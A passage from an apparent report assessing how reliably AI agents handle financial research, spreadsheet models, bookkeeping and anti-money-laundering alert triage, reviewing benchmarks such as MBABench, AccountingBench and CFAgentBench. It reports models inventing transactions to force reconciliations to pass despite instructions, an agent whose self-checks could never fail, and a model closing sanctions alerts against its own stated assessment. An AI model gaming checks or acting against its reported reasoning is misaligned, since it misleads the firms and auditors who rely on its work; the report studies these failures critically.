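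The program's diagnosis also varied somewhat. It reported the wrong-period error in four of its five analyses of the development questions, but under a different label each time. A firm that counted its agent's failures by label would have recorded four separate problems instead of one recurring error.

The study tested one agent on a small set of questions, and the agent's model is no longer close to the best. Vals AI reports that the model's successor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 51% on version 2 of the benchmark, 14 points below the leader. A newer model might vary less. Galeone and colleagues also used their own judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, to mark the answers, so their scores aren't comparable with the published ones. They work for Alomana, the company behind AloLab, so they have an interest in finding that most failures lie in the parts of an agent that such software can adjust. Their report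 that AloLab failed to improve accuracy is more credible because it goes against that interest.

### The same answer by a different path

Agents can also vary in how they reach an answer. DFAH-Bench, a 2026 benchmark by Raffi Khatchadourian, has agents repeat the same financial decision. Galeone and colleagues report that the decisions matched 94–95% of the time, but the exact sequence of tools matched only 67–69%.

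The first figure measures agreement, not accuracy. The second could make agents look more erratic than they are, since it counts any change in the sequence as a difference. An auditor has little reason to object if an agent finds the same annual report through a web search in one run and through EDGAR in another, then does the same calculation.

The important parts of the audit trail are which company and period the agent looked at, which documents and figures it relied on, how it calculated the result, and whether it made the checks the firm requires. A change in any of these matters even when the answer stays the same. Suppose an agent recommends a loan after reading the borrower's covenants (the conditions attached to its existing debt), then on a second run recommends it without reading them. The second recommendation may be equally correct, but the bank can't defend it, and if the agent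 skips the covenants for the next borrower, it may miss a breach.

The way an agent reaches a correct answer can also make that answer inadmissible. Jiang and colleagues gave their agents a cut-off date for each assignment so that they could not look up the results they were meant to forecast. When GPT-6 Astra worked on the open web, 57% of its runs included sources from after the cut-off. In the Tesla case, it had restricted its search to earlier dates and still received a page with the actual deliveries for the quarter it was supposed to forecast. Its overall score was 68.3, almost the same as its 68.1 with a database that blocked later documents, so the problem could not be detected from the score. A bank would face a similar problem if an agent reached a sound recommendation using another client's confidential file.

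Checking only the sources is not enough either. One of Jiang and colleagues' assignments covered the funding needs of AEP, an American electricity company. AEP's operating cash flow had risen by $750 million, but its investment spending had risen by $1,255 million, so it needed $505 million more in outside funding. All eleven systems found the eight figures required. Only five calculated the shortfall for both periods, and only five reached the conclusion the evidence supported.

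One response is to mark the working as well as the answer. According to Galeone and colleagues, BigFinanceBench, another benchmark from 2026, marks an agent's visible derivation step by step, with points for each stage of an analyst's work. This can distinguish an agent that chose the wrong filing from one that chose the right filing but miscalculated. It can also expose a correct answer with a faulty derivation. But analysts often have more than one sound way to reach a figure, and a rubric based on one expert's method could penalise the others.

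*Reliable Evaluation of AI Agents for Investment Research* (Tian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead scores the final report separately from the way the agent produced it. This seems more useful for an auditor, because a good report can't then make up for a missing check.

### Checking the marking

All these scores depend on the questions, answer keys and judges being right, and the change from version 2 to version 2.1 shows how much that can matter. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.6% on version 2 and 67.9% on version 2.1, while Gemini 4 Argon rose only from 65.4% to 67.7%. According to Vals AI, Opus went from eleventh place to first when the new version launched, although the models had not changed. A bank choosing between the two on the version 2 results would have relied on a seven-point gap that disappeared in version 2.1.

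An answer can pass every check and still mislead. Vals AI's page for version 2 shows one such answer, about whether Centene, an American health insurer, had to pay rebates to policyholders in 2020 or 2025. Insurers owe these rebates when they spend too little of their premiums on medical care. The answer begins with "no", based on the company's overall spending ratio. According to a note below, however, the law applies the test to individual plans, and Centene had recorded liabilities for such rebates of $238 million at the end of 2020 and $294 million at the end of 2025. If the note is right, some policyholders were owed money in both years, and a compliance officer who read only the first line of the answer would wrongly conclude that none were.

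A hard question can also easily be mistaken for a faulty one. One test question in Galeone and colleagues' study was about ASP Isotopes' profit margin for years ending in February, although the company reports by calendar year. A language model that reviewed the failures concluded that the benchmark was at fault, and for a time the researchers did too. The correct figures belonged to Renergen, a South African company that ASP Isotopes had agreed to buy, and were in an attachment to one of ASP Isotopes' filings. In one run, the agent's search returned that attachment, but the agent used ASP Isotopes' own quarterly figures instead.

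When tolerances are strict, one small discrepancy can cause an agent to fail several criteria. In three runs on a question about Caesars Entertainment, the agent used three different bases for the same figure, each between 0.6% and 2.1% away from the answer key. The tolerance was 0.5%, and the agent failed all eight criteria every time. No figure it retrieved in any of the runs reproduced the key, so an expert would have to examine the question to determine how much the agent was at fault.

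Tian and colleagues, who work for a financial data company in Shanghai, looked for such problems systematically. They ran three agents on 62 investment research tasks and checked each of the 186 resulting records before accepting its score.

| What they checked | Records with a problem |
|---|---|
| Whether the task, the agent's work and the criteria belonged together | 0 (0%) |
| Whether the reference answer had valid sources, figures and dates | 35 (18.8%) |
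| Whether the agent's output and record of actions were complete and consistent | 28 (15.1%) |
| Whether the marking followed the rules and matched the evidence | 90 (48.4%) |

The team resolved all of these before accepting the scores. Since the three agents shared each task's reference material, the 35 reference problems must have affected at least 12 of the 62 tasks. Reference problems are the most worrying because more judging can't reveal them. In the test by Galeone and colleagues, the judge's votes were unanimous on all but 4 of 1,080 criteria, but they would be just as consistent if the answer key were wrong.

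Tian and colleagues also had two language models independently mark the less clear-cut criteria. They referred 236 of the 484 pairs of marks for further examination, 35 of them with a proposed correction. A referral doesn't mean that either mark was wrong. The experts' adjustments lowered the agents' average scores by only 0.1 to 1.5 points, but they cut the second-placed agent's lead over the third from 1.8 points to 0.8. Unreviewed marks may therefore be accurate enough to distinguish a strong agent from a weak one but too rough to rank two close competitors. The adjustments understate the effect of checking, because the team had corrected the faulty reference answers before the marking began.

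A rubric can also reward the wrong behaviour. One assignment in *Investor's Last Exam* asked for a range for the future revenue of Amazon's cloud business. The original rubric rewarded narrow ranges, and one model earned 15.8 points for a narrow range that missed the actual result. After expert review, *Investor's Last Exam* tied the credit for narrowness to accuracy, and the model's revised range, which also missed, earned no points for narrowness. An investor who relied on the original rubric would have favoured overconfident agents.

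GPT-6 Astra came first in that benchmark, 1.2 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5, but it also marked the criteria that required interpretation. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that models can favour their own work, and a slight bias would be enough to produce a lead that small.

Finally, scores depend on what counts as an answer. In their main results, Jiang and colleagues give credit for the last answer they could find, even if the agent never submitted it in the required form. Tencent's Hunyuan 4 Preview stopped without submitting in 17 runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 had all three permitted submissions rejected on five assignments. When only accepted submissions count, Hunyuan falls from 60.4 to 47.7 and Opus from 66.9 to 62.7. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash falls from 63.0 to 53.0, which takes it from third place to eighth. The more lenient score is the better measure of financial reasoning. The stricter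 one is more useful to a firm that needs a finished report by a deadline, unless it plans to have someone retrieve the unfinished work.

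## Financial models and company accounts: MBABench and AccountingBench

A question about a company filing usually has one answer, whereas a financial model or a set of accounts contains thousands of figures that depend on one another. Other people also keep using the model or accounts long after the author has finished.

The most demanding public test of this work is MBABench-2.0, from October 2026. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) describes its 101 tasks, in which an agent builds a spreadsheet model from scratch, such as a company valuation, a debt schedule or a retirement plan. The agent receives a workbook with instructions, assumptions and a list of questions, and a style guide like those firms give their staff. It has to design the sheets, write the formulas and link its answers to them. The researchers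 estimate that the longest task would take an analyst with three years' experience 33 hours.

The team, mainly at Columbia Business School, wrote all the tasks itself and published them with their solutions. Copyright and similar restrictions had limited the first version's release to 38 of its 202 tasks (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026, *MBABench*). Anyone can now check the answer keys, but future models may also train on them.

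### What counts as a good workbook

Poeltl and colleagues mark each workbook on the 105 to 126 of their 129 criteria that apply to its task. The most important criterion is that every answer is correct and comes from a working formula. A workbook fails this criterion if even one number is wrong, missing or typed in. The other criteria are about whether a colleague could use the model. For example, the assumptions should be in one place, the formulas should be short enough to follow, and the model should still work when someone changes the start date.

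To pass, a workbook must have every answer right and break at most one of the 12 most important criteria, two of the next 41, three of the next 52 and two of the last 24. An LLM judge checks 109 of the criteria, and fixed rules check the rest. Experts who marked 12 of the workbooks found that the judge had missed 11% of real faults and reported a fault in about 2% of cases where there was none. The pass rates are therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

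The researchers tested 20 agents, built by running eight models in up to four harnesses each, once on every task. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex harness, passed 16% of the tasks (95% interval roughly 10% to 24%), and several agents passed none. With only one run per task, the results don't show whether Astra would pass the same tasks again.

Agents did much better on the calculations alone. The top agents got most of the easy tasks right. The most accurate agent answered every question in a task correctly 59% of the time on tasks rated medium or harder, and 45% of the time on the 20 hard tasks. This is a strict standard, since one task has 130 questions.

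That task requires a daily model of a company's finances over ten years, followed by a valuation. Only Claude Fable 5.1, working in Anthropic's Cowork product, got all 130 answers right. It still failed the task because it had hard-coded the dates in the formulas and the financial model broke when important inputs changed. This might not matter to a firm that needed a single valuation, but one that planned to update the model every quarter would have to rebuild much of it.

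Poeltl and colleagues also publish a partial-credit score, on which results are much higher. Fable 5.1 averaged 90 out of 100 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness. But an agent that returned the workbook unchanged would score about 50, because many criteria concern structure and formatting. A buyer who sees a score of 90 should ask how many of the workbooks were usable.

### Tidy workbooks with wrong numbers

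The researchers examined every workbook with a wrong answer and sorted the failures by cause.

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the instructions | 44% | Paying a full month's salary twice a month |
| Poor professional judgment | 28% | Repaying debt only from cash while an agreed credit line sat unused |
| Technical or delivery failure | 15% | Leaving every answer cell blank |
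| Building the model incorrectly | 11% | Including 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46 |
| No check for plausibility | 2% | Letting a product's share of customers grow past 100% |

The mix of errors depends heavily on the agent's strength. Among the 12 agents that used Claude or GPT models, misreading and poor judgment caused 85% of the erroneous attempts, while errors in building or delivering the financial model caused 13%. Among the eight agents that used Gemini, Grok, Kimi or Qwen models, the figures were 52% and 47%. Poeltl and colleagues found that the stronger agents made far fewer errors in building and delivery, but no fewer misreadings or errors of judgment.

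This matters because a broken workbook is usually easy to spot, since its cells are blank or show error messages, or its balance sheet doesn't balance. But if an agent counts everyone's salary twice, the extra cost flows correctly into profit, cash and tax, and the balance sheet still balances. To find the mistake, a reviewer has to check the model against the instructions.

At 59% accuracy, if an agent built 100 financial models of medium or greater difficulty, 41 would contain a wrong answer. If 13% of those 41 were wrong because of errors in building and delivery, a reviewer who caught every such error would remove about 5, leaving 36 wrong models among the 95 that looked sound. With the weaker group's mix of errors, the same reviewer would catch nearly half of the wrong models.

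Wrong answers can also look reasonable. The ten-year task requires the value on 20 July 2027, but Excel's standard function for discounting future cash gives the value on 31 December 2026. At a discount rate of 10% a year, an agent that did not adjust for the 201-day difference would value the business about 5% too low, an error few reviewers would notice from the result alone.

The agents' own checks were little help. In one task, Astra set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then checked that the forecast lay between the lowest and highest of those years, which an average always does. In dozens of workbooks, the main warning indicator showed "OK" even though some of the checks behind it had stopped working.

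Asking a second agent may not help much either, because it may make the same mistake. One question in the ten-year task asked how much cash had come from issuing shares. The correct answer was 26.4 million, but seven agents gave the total balance of share capital, 933.6 million. So many agents made this mistake that the question's wording may have been partly the cause, and an employee might have asked what it meant. The agents worked from a single set of instructions, so the test can't show how many misreadings a short conversation would have prevented.

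A separate test supports the finding that agents are better at building financial models than at filling them with the right numbers. Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026) gives agents modeling tasks that would take an expert at least five hours. When Claude Fable 5.1, the top scorer, built workbooks from scratch, it met 89% of the checks on formulas but 64% of the checks on values. A correct formula can still give a wrong result if it refers to a cell containing a wrong number. Fable's overall score was 77%, far above any pass rate on MBABench-2.0, but the two measures are not directly comparable because Vals AI awards partial credit.

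### Errors carried from month to month

Company accounts add a further difficulty because each month starts from the previous month's balances. To close the books each month, an accountant records the transactions, reconciles the ledger with outside records such as bank statements, and settles the final balances.

In 2025 Penrose, a New York company that sells accounting software, had language models do this with a year of records from a real software company. Its test, AccountingBench, compared the models' balances with those of a certified public accountant. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025), Penrose reported that the strongest models were typically within 1% of the accountant's balances after the first month. Later the gap grew to more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. The models put some transactions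 in the wrong category and recorded others before they had understood the source data. They then struggled to undo these mistakes and eventually stopped trying.

The models nevertheless kept passing the reconciliation checks. In a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage, readers quote Penrose's explanation that a model could invent transactions, or bring in unrelated ones, until the totals matched. Penrose had explicitly told the models not to do this. Some readers pointed out that human bookkeepers also force accounts to balance, using "plug entries". A reconciliation is good evidence only if whoever prepares the accounts can't make up the entries that satisfy it. A firm could require a source document for every entry and have separate software compare the ledger with the bank's own records.

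AccountingBench's percentages are weak evidence about current agents because it covers one company and models that are now well over a year old, and Penrose stood to gain if general-purpose models did badly. But small errors build up because of how accounting works, so that problem applies to any agent.

Suppose a company has monthly revenue of $1,000,000 and costs of $900,000, so its profit is $100,000. Each month an agent records $9,000 of software subscriptions, 1% of costs, as an asset instead of an expense, which raises reported profit to $109,000. If nobody corrects the error for twelve months, the company reports a profit of $1,308,000 instead of $1,200,000, ignoring tax and depreciation.

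A 1% error in costs therefore causes a 9% error in profit. If c is the misclassified share of costs and m is the profit margin, profit is too high by c(1 − m)/m. The same 1% error makes profit 19% too high at a 5% margin and 4% too high at a 20% margin.

The percentage error in profit is the same in December as in January, so comparing months would not reveal it. The false asset grows from $9,000 in January to $108,000 in December, and writing it all off in a single month would turn that month's profit into a loss. A bank reconciliation would not reveal the error either, because the company did pay the $9,000 each month.

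Other misclassifications do less damage. If the agent had recorded the subscriptions under marketing, total profit would still have been correct, but marketing costs would have been overstated.

Agents still make errors of this kind in newer tests, but most of these tests use separate questions instead of consecutive months. DualEntry, which sells accounting software, has models classify transactions and write journal entries, and software marks the results by fixed rules. Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* reports a best score of 77.3%, for ChatGPT 5.4. In a later ranking, DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026), no model exceeded 85%. Some categories are small. DualEntry lists 13 questions on classifying transactions, so one answer changes that category's score by almost eight percentage points.

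The FinBalance benchmark comes closer to a full set of accounts, because models must turn source documents into journal entries and then into a balance sheet. PulseAugur's *New benchmark reveals LLMs struggle with multi-document accounting reconciliation* reports large gaps between the balance sheets that models presented and the ones their own entries produced. A firm can guard against this particular fault by using ordinary software to calculate the balance sheet from the entries.

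### The same accounting tasks, five times

*CFAgentBench* (Srivastava, 2026) measures whether agents can repeat routine accounting work. Rishi Srivastava of Beiing Human built it around construction firms, which have to keep their project, payroll, billing and bank records consistent. Emails from Beiing Human's customers inspired some of the tasks. The agent works in 35 simulated applications, and software then compares the records from before and after. To pass, the agent must make every required change and no prohibited one, and state any conclusion the task asks for. It must prepare any payment, payroll release, signature or official filing but leave the approval to a person, and it fails if it makes a payment itself, even the correct one.

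The main results in Srivastava's *How Reliable Are AI Agents at Construction Finance Work?* (2026) come from 40 of the 1,014 tasks he has specified, which three models attempted five times each. He states this further down the article, but opens by telling finance managers that the benchmark tested agents on all 1,014.

| Work | Tasks | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
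| Checking payroll reports | 6 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Month-end subcontract costs | 6 | 97% / 83% | 80% / 17% | 100% / 100% |
| Drafting bills to project owners | 6 | 37% / 0% | 90% / 67% | 87% / 50% |
| Updating cost forecasts | 8 | 78% / 25% | 7% / 0% | 38% / 0% |
| Coding invoices and holding payments | 6 | 43% / 0% | 3% / 0% | 3% / 0% |
| Matching invoices between systems | 6 | 30% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
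| All tasks, including two others | 40 | 67% / 38% | 45% / 30% | 54% / 40% |

The first figure in each cell is the success rate on a single run, and the second is pass^5. DeepSeek-V3.1 has the highest single-run success rate but completed 15 of the 40 tasks every time, one fewer than Qwen2.5-72B. With so few tasks, both rankings are uncertain.

As on CoworkerBench, DeepSeek is dependable on some kinds of work and erratic on others, a difference the averages do not show. A firm could use these results to decide what to test next, but they are not enough to justify handing payroll to the model, because all six payroll tasks are the same check on different construction jobs.

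Tasks that are quick for a person can also be unsafe to delegate. Five of the tasks involve holding a payment because of a subcontractor's insurance certificate, and each would take a person less than five minutes. No model did any of them correctly in all five attempts.

Srivastava reports that no model made a prohibited payment. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the simulated systems intercept every payment command and record it as awaiting approval. The paper's main text counts such a command as correct if it matches the intended payment, but an appendix says that issuing one fails the task. Under either rule, the protection came from the software's block, and a firm would be wise to install the same block in its own systems.

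None of the three models was among the strongest available, and Srivastava says the results may not hold for the strongest models. The experiment cost $5.14, so a firm could afford to repeat it with a current model.

### How often do accountants get it wrong?

An agent can be useful without being perfect, since people also make mistakes in spreadsheets and ledgers. Poeltl and colleagues recall that in 2008 an unclear spreadsheet led Barclays to buy 179 more of Lehman Brothers' assets than it intended. *SpreadsheetArena* (2026), a study of AI-generated spreadsheets, notes that such errors can be hard to see, citing earlier research on spreadsheets made by people.

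None of these benchmarks measures how often a person would fail. AccountingBench used an accountant's books as the answer key, so it counted every disagreement as the model's error. Poeltl and colleagues chose not to report a human pass rate, because it would depend on the modellers' experience, the time allowed and whether anyone reviewed their work. Such conditions can matter a lot. In CoworkerBench, professionals working in an unfamiliar company with a fast clock passed only 6% of their simulated workdays. Without a human pass rate, nobody can say whether 16% is far below what a competent analyst would achieve under the same rules.

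Audit inspections do not fill the gap. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States, publishes the share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies. In those audits, the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, but the accounts may have been correct. The deficiency rate is therefore closer to a measure of how often auditors check too little. It also does not describe a typical audit, because the Board chooses many audits that look risky, and each audit covers a whole company instead of one transaction or workbook.

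Corrections to published accounts are no better as a baseline, because they include only errors that somebody found. *AuditBench*, a test of language models on financial statements, assumes that auditors frequently miss errors.

A fair comparison would give an accountant and an agent the same months of records and have a third person mark both sets of books without knowing whose they were. It would also compare the books after the firm's normal review, since few firms rely on a first draft from either. The nearest evidence is a Stanford and MIT study of accountants who used AI bookkeeping tools. Public Accountant reports that these accountants closed the month 7.5 days sooner on average, with no loss of quality. They still did the work themselves, so the study supports giving accountants such tools but doesn't support letting an agent close the books alone.

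## Compliance: agents that close money-laundering and sanctions alerts

Banks have to look for customers and payments linked to crime or sanctions, and most of the alerts their systems raise are false alarms. Clearing them is repetitive work under written rules, so it seems well suited to an agent. But a wrongly closed alert drops out of the queue, which makes the mistake harder to find than an error in a company's accounts, which stays in the ledger.

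### From alert to report

Suppose a café makes nine cash deposits in two weeks, each just below the amount that the bank would have to report. A monitoring system applies a rule about such deposits and raises an alert. An analyst looks up who owns the café, what it usually deposits, whom it pays and whether it has triggered earlier alerts. The analyst then closes the alert, keeps the account under watch, or escalates the alert to an investigator. If the investigator finds no innocent explanation, the bank may send a suspicious activity report to the authorities. As Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, note, few alerts get that far. (AML stands for anti-money-laundering.)

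Sanctions alerts come from software that compares names in customer records and payments with government lists of sanctioned people and organisations. Many of the listed people have common names, several aliases and more than one spelling, so almost all the matches are with people who aren't on the list. An analyst decides whether the customer is the listed person, mainly by comparing names and dates of birth.

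When an analyst escalates a harmless alert, the bank finds out about the mistake because an investigator spends time on the alert and then closes it. Closing a suspicious alert is a harder mistake to detect, because nobody has a reason to reopen the alert and the customer won't complain. The bank may never learn of it, or may learn of it years later from an audit or a police inquiry. Meanwhile, the money keeps moving, and in a sanctions case the bank may have broken the law.

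### Why accuracy hides missed cases

Suppose that 500 of a bank's 10,000 alerts are truly suspicious. An agent catches 95% of those and correctly closes 98% of the rest.

| | Suspicious alerts | Harmless alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent escalates | 475 | 190 |
| Agent closes | 25 | 9,310 |

The agent is 97.9% accurate but misses 25 suspicious alerts. A program that closed every alert would be 95% accurate and miss all 500. A second agent that caught only 80% of the suspicious alerts but correctly closed 99% of the rest would miss 100. It would still be slightly more accurate than the first, with 9,805 correct decisions instead of 9,785.

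Checking a random sample of closed alerts may not reveal the problem. The first agent closed 9,335 alerts, and a sample of 200 would contain none of the 25 misses about 58% of the time. By the 3/n rule, a clean sample of 200 shows only that misses make up less than about 1.5% of the closed alerts. That could be as many as 140 alerts, in which case the agent would be missing nearly a quarter of all suspicious activity. The bank would have to recheck about 1,050 closed alerts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 25 misses.

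Targeted sampling can find misses with less work. Suppose 20 of the 25 misses are among the 1,000 closed alerts the bank considers riskiest, such as those involving shell companies. A random 200 from that group would include at least one miss about 99% of the time. But the bank couldn't calculate the agent's overall miss rate from this sample, and it would overlook any kind of laundering it hadn't thought to look for, so it also needs a random sample of all closed alerts.

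A test of an agent that closes alerts should report how many suspicious cases it included, how many the agent missed, and how serious each miss was, since missing a payment to an arms dealer is worse than missing a small transfer that breaks a reporting rule. Showing a miss rate below 1% takes about 300 suspicious cases with no misses. If one alert in twenty is suspicious, a random sample would need about 6,000 alerts, all properly investigated. A bank could save work by adding old cases that led to reports, but these would only test whether the agent catches patterns that somebody had already caught.

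### The Federal Reserve staff study

In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025), both on the staff of the Federal Reserve Board, tested one step of sanctions work, deciding whether two names or addresses refer to the same organisation. They took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from the US sanctions lists and paired each with an identical copy, an unrelated entry, a variant of the original (such as "Ltd" for "Limited") and a similar entry belonging to someone else. GPT-4o generated the close variants and the researchers reviewed them, so they knew the right answer for every pair.

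Eight language models from four developers each scored all 2,756 pairs for similarity. On average, the four larger models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best conventional matching software and found 11% more of the true matches. The smaller models produced 80% fewer false positives and found about as many true matches as the larger ones. Conventional software tended to give high scores to both true variants and lookalikes, which is why banks that use it get so many false alarms.

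These are relative figures, so they don't give the miss rate. An 11% improvement could mean finding 89% of matches instead of 80%, or nearly 100% instead of 90%. The models separated matches from non-matches almost perfectly, but half the test pairs were true matches and a quarter were identical, whereas true matches are rare in a bank's queue.

The test also left out some of the hardest cases. Allen and Hatfield excluded people's names because many on the US lists are phonetic transliterations. They chose ten countries whose main languages use the Roman alphabet, although the languages most common on the lists include Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi. They did not compare the models with human analysts. The models only compared pairs of strings and did not investigate customers. The results support using a language model to help with matching but can't show whether an agent could safely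 close alerts.

The larger models were also slow, taking almost half a second per pair, while conventional software compared 400 pairs in about seven milliseconds. Allen and Hatfield cut the models' time by 45%, with no loss of accuracy, by using conventional software for the easy pairs and sending only the uncertain ones to a model.

### Closing alerts under a written policy

*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) describes a test that includes both people's names and the decision to close an alert. Huyut, who works for a Turkish bank, created 12,200 fictional customers. Of these, 1,200 represented people on the British and EU sanctions lists, some with names respelt as a Turkish bank might record them or with a small error in the date of birth. The rest represented people who were not on the lists, but many had the same name as a listed person, or a similar one.

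Three models that a bank can run on its own computers decided whether to close each alert. The policy allowed them to close an alert only on clear evidence that the customer was someone else, such as a conflicting date of birth or a genuinely different name. For comparison, a simple program closed alerts using only the policy's rule on dates and escalated the rest. The table covers alerts from conventional name matching and excludes some faulty test cases.

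| Method | Listed people missed (of 1,097) | Innocent customers escalated (of 1,653) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date rule | 0 | 298 | 89.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 206 | 91.7% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 24 | 86 | 96.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17 | 7 | 99.1% |

Gemma is the most accurate, but it cleared 17 listed people, while the date rule cleared none. The bank has to decide whether avoiding 291 unnecessary escalations is worth the risk of clearing listed people, and it can't decide that by comparing accuracy alone.

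Each model failed in a different way. DeepSeek's errors came mostly from treating small slips in dates as conflicts, although the policy told it not to. Gemma often mistook a change in word order or a typing error for a different name. In 17 of its 24 misses, Qwen closed the alert even though its own assessment called for escalation. A reviewer who read only Qwen's reasoning in those cases would have found nothing wrong. Simple software could catch these mismatches by comparing each decision with the assessment behind it.

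Huyut decided in advance that a model would pass as safe if its miss rate was reliably within two percentage points of the date rule's. All three models passed, but only because of an error in the data. For 21 listed people, the program meant to create small date slips had instead created real conflicts between dates. The date rule correctly closed the resulting alerts, but the scoring counted them as misses, which made the rule look about as unsafe as the models. Without those cases, none of the models passed.

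The same error had appeared in a smaller pilot, where Huyut did not investigate it. The rule should have missed no one, so any miss pointed to a fault in the test. Other banks could also use a simple rule to check their test data.

The matching software raised no alert for 83 of the 1,200 listed people, more than three times as many as any model cleared. A test of the agent alone would not count these misses. Of the 83 people, 62 had Arabic names in Turkish spelling.

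Huyut recommends using ordinary code to compare dates and having people review a sample of the alerts the model closes. Reviewing only the escalated alerts would not reveal the model's misses. The miss rate of a system combining code and model is unknown because Huyut did not test one.

### Customer checks with real cases

Tests that use real customers rather than fictional ones have to treat somebody's judgement as the right answer, because the researcher doesn't already know who is on the list. *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent called ARIA on 11,846 real name checks from TikTok Pay, a payment service, of which only 156 were true matches. ARIA used GPT-4o and could ask the company's compliance experts questions, up to a fixed limit.

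| Questions allowed | Matches missed (of 156) | Harmless cases flagged (of 11,690) |
|---|---|---|
| None (a basic GPT-4o agent) | 46 | about 4,050 |
| 50 | 31 | about 3,330 |
| 1,000 | 17 | about 2,310 |
| No limit (3,121 asked) | 9 | about 1,390 |

With unlimited help, ARIA caught 147 of the matches. It still missed about 6% (95% interval 3% to 11%), even though it asked roughly one question for every four cases. Its overall accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 98.7% for an agent that approved everyone, but that agent would have caught no matches.

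He and colleagues give the human experts a perfect score, apparently because the experts' decisions were the answer key. The comparison therefore can't show how often the experts were wrong. It does show that ARIA was much faster, taking under half a minute per case instead of 12 minutes. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one might miss fewer matches.

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that check new customers' identities for a consumer credit product. The agents cut the process from several days to one day in about four in five cases. This measures speed rather than reliability, since an agent could also save time by approving every applicant without checking.

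Internal audit, not simulated attacks, uncovered the most serious failures in that deployment. Because the agents' document store contained an outdated policy, they demanded extra checks from customers who no longer needed them. The audit also found that nobody could trace the logs of the agents' actions to individual decisions. If the policy had been too lax instead, the agents would have skipped necessary checks, and customers would have had little reason to complain.

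*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* does not report how often the agents approved someone they should have stopped. None of these studies reports error rates for agents closing alerts in live use, or compares an agent with human analysts whose decisions someone else had checked. A bank therefore can't tell from this evidence whether an agent's miss rate of 2% or 6% would be better or worse than its current one.

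The choice of test cases can also make some customer checks too easy. In *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance*, Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026) built an agent that searches the web for damaging news about a customer. They tested whether it could distinguish sanctioned people, politicians and people on regulators' watchlists from clean names taken from academic sources. Sanctions often make the news, so this test may not show how well the agent would do with a little-known customer whose crimes were reported once in a local newspaper.

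### Investigating suspicious money

Decisions on money-laundering alerts are harder to grade than decisions on sanctions alerts because there is no official list of launderers. Torres and colleagues used synthetic alerts and transactions to test a system that must cite evidence for each claim. Its F1 score for escalation, which combines the share of escalations that were justified with the share of suspicious alerts it caught, was 0.62.

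A system with an F1 of 0.62 could miss 10% of suspicious alerts, with just over half of its escalations unnecessary, or miss 50% of them, with fewer than a fifth of its escalations unnecessary. A bank needs the miss rate and the share of unnecessary escalations reported separately to know how much suspicious activity the system would miss.

Cryptocurrency transfers are publicly recorded, so researchers can test agents on real cases. In *AMLBench*, Fu, Xiang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent using GPT-6 Astra a few known transfers from each of 24 security incidents and asked it to trace the rest of the money. They marked its answers against labels from two earlier studies. In the median case, 95% of the transfers it submitted were relevant, but it found only 66% of the relevant transfers. In each of the three largest cases, it found fewer than 2%.

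A reviewer reading the agent's report on one of those large cases would find that most of the listed transfers were relevant and might assume the list was complete. Checking those transfers would not reveal the missing ones, so the reviewer would also need to know which accounts the agent had not explored.

An agent can find the evidence and still fail to submit it. In the BadgerDAO case, the agent's searches returned all 189 relevant transfers, but it submitted six transfers, only one of which was relevant, and that one was among its starting clues. Fu and colleagues ran each case once in this test, so the results don't show whether the agent would make the same mistake again.

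Some omissions did little harm. In the Lendf.Me case, the agent saw 193 relevant transfers but left them out, and 192 of them had a value of zero. The benchmark counts each as a miss, regardless of value. For a bank, it would be useful to also measure how much money the agent failed to trace.

### ECOM1 and the importance of the harness

ECOM1, a 2026 competition run by BitGN for people who build agents, gives some idea of how much an agent's results depend on its harness. According to BitGN's *ECOM1 Agentic e-commerce*, the agents handled discounts, refunds, fraud checks and failed card payments in a simulated online shop. Competitors could choose any model and harness, and had three hours to run their agents on 100 tasks without seeing their scores.

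An agent could make the right decision and still score zero if it cited the wrong record, according to BitGN's *Exoskeleton* (2026). The Exoskeleton entry used GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, to interpret each request and choose the tools, while ordinary code enforced the rules on security, evidence and answer format. Its two blind runs scored 71.8 and 74.7 out of 100, and the better run came tenth overall.

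Another entry, which gave an open model from Xiaomi a place to run code, also scored 71.8 on the same tasks (BitGN, *The Cited Sandbox*, 2026). An adapted off-the-shelf agent scored 57.3 (BitGN, *Tuned Hermes*, 2026). The competitors changed the model and harness together, so these scores don't show the effect of either one alone. BitGN chose these entries as examples to learn from, so they may be better than typical entries.

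Scores rose sharply after the competition, when builders could see their results and improve their agents. Exoskeleton reached 97.4 and the off-the-shelf agent reached 81. Part of the gain may not carry over to new tasks, as with the tuned investment research agent. A bank comparing vendors should therefore ask for results on cases the vendor has not seen, such as the bank's own closed alerts.

Even with code enforcing the rules, wrong or missing references accounted for about three fifths of the points Exoskeleton lost, causing 17 zero scores in one blind run and 15 in the other. Code can check that an agent has cited a record in the right form, but choosing the right record may still require judgement. An agent could likewise close an alert with a correctly formatted reference to the wrong customer's file.

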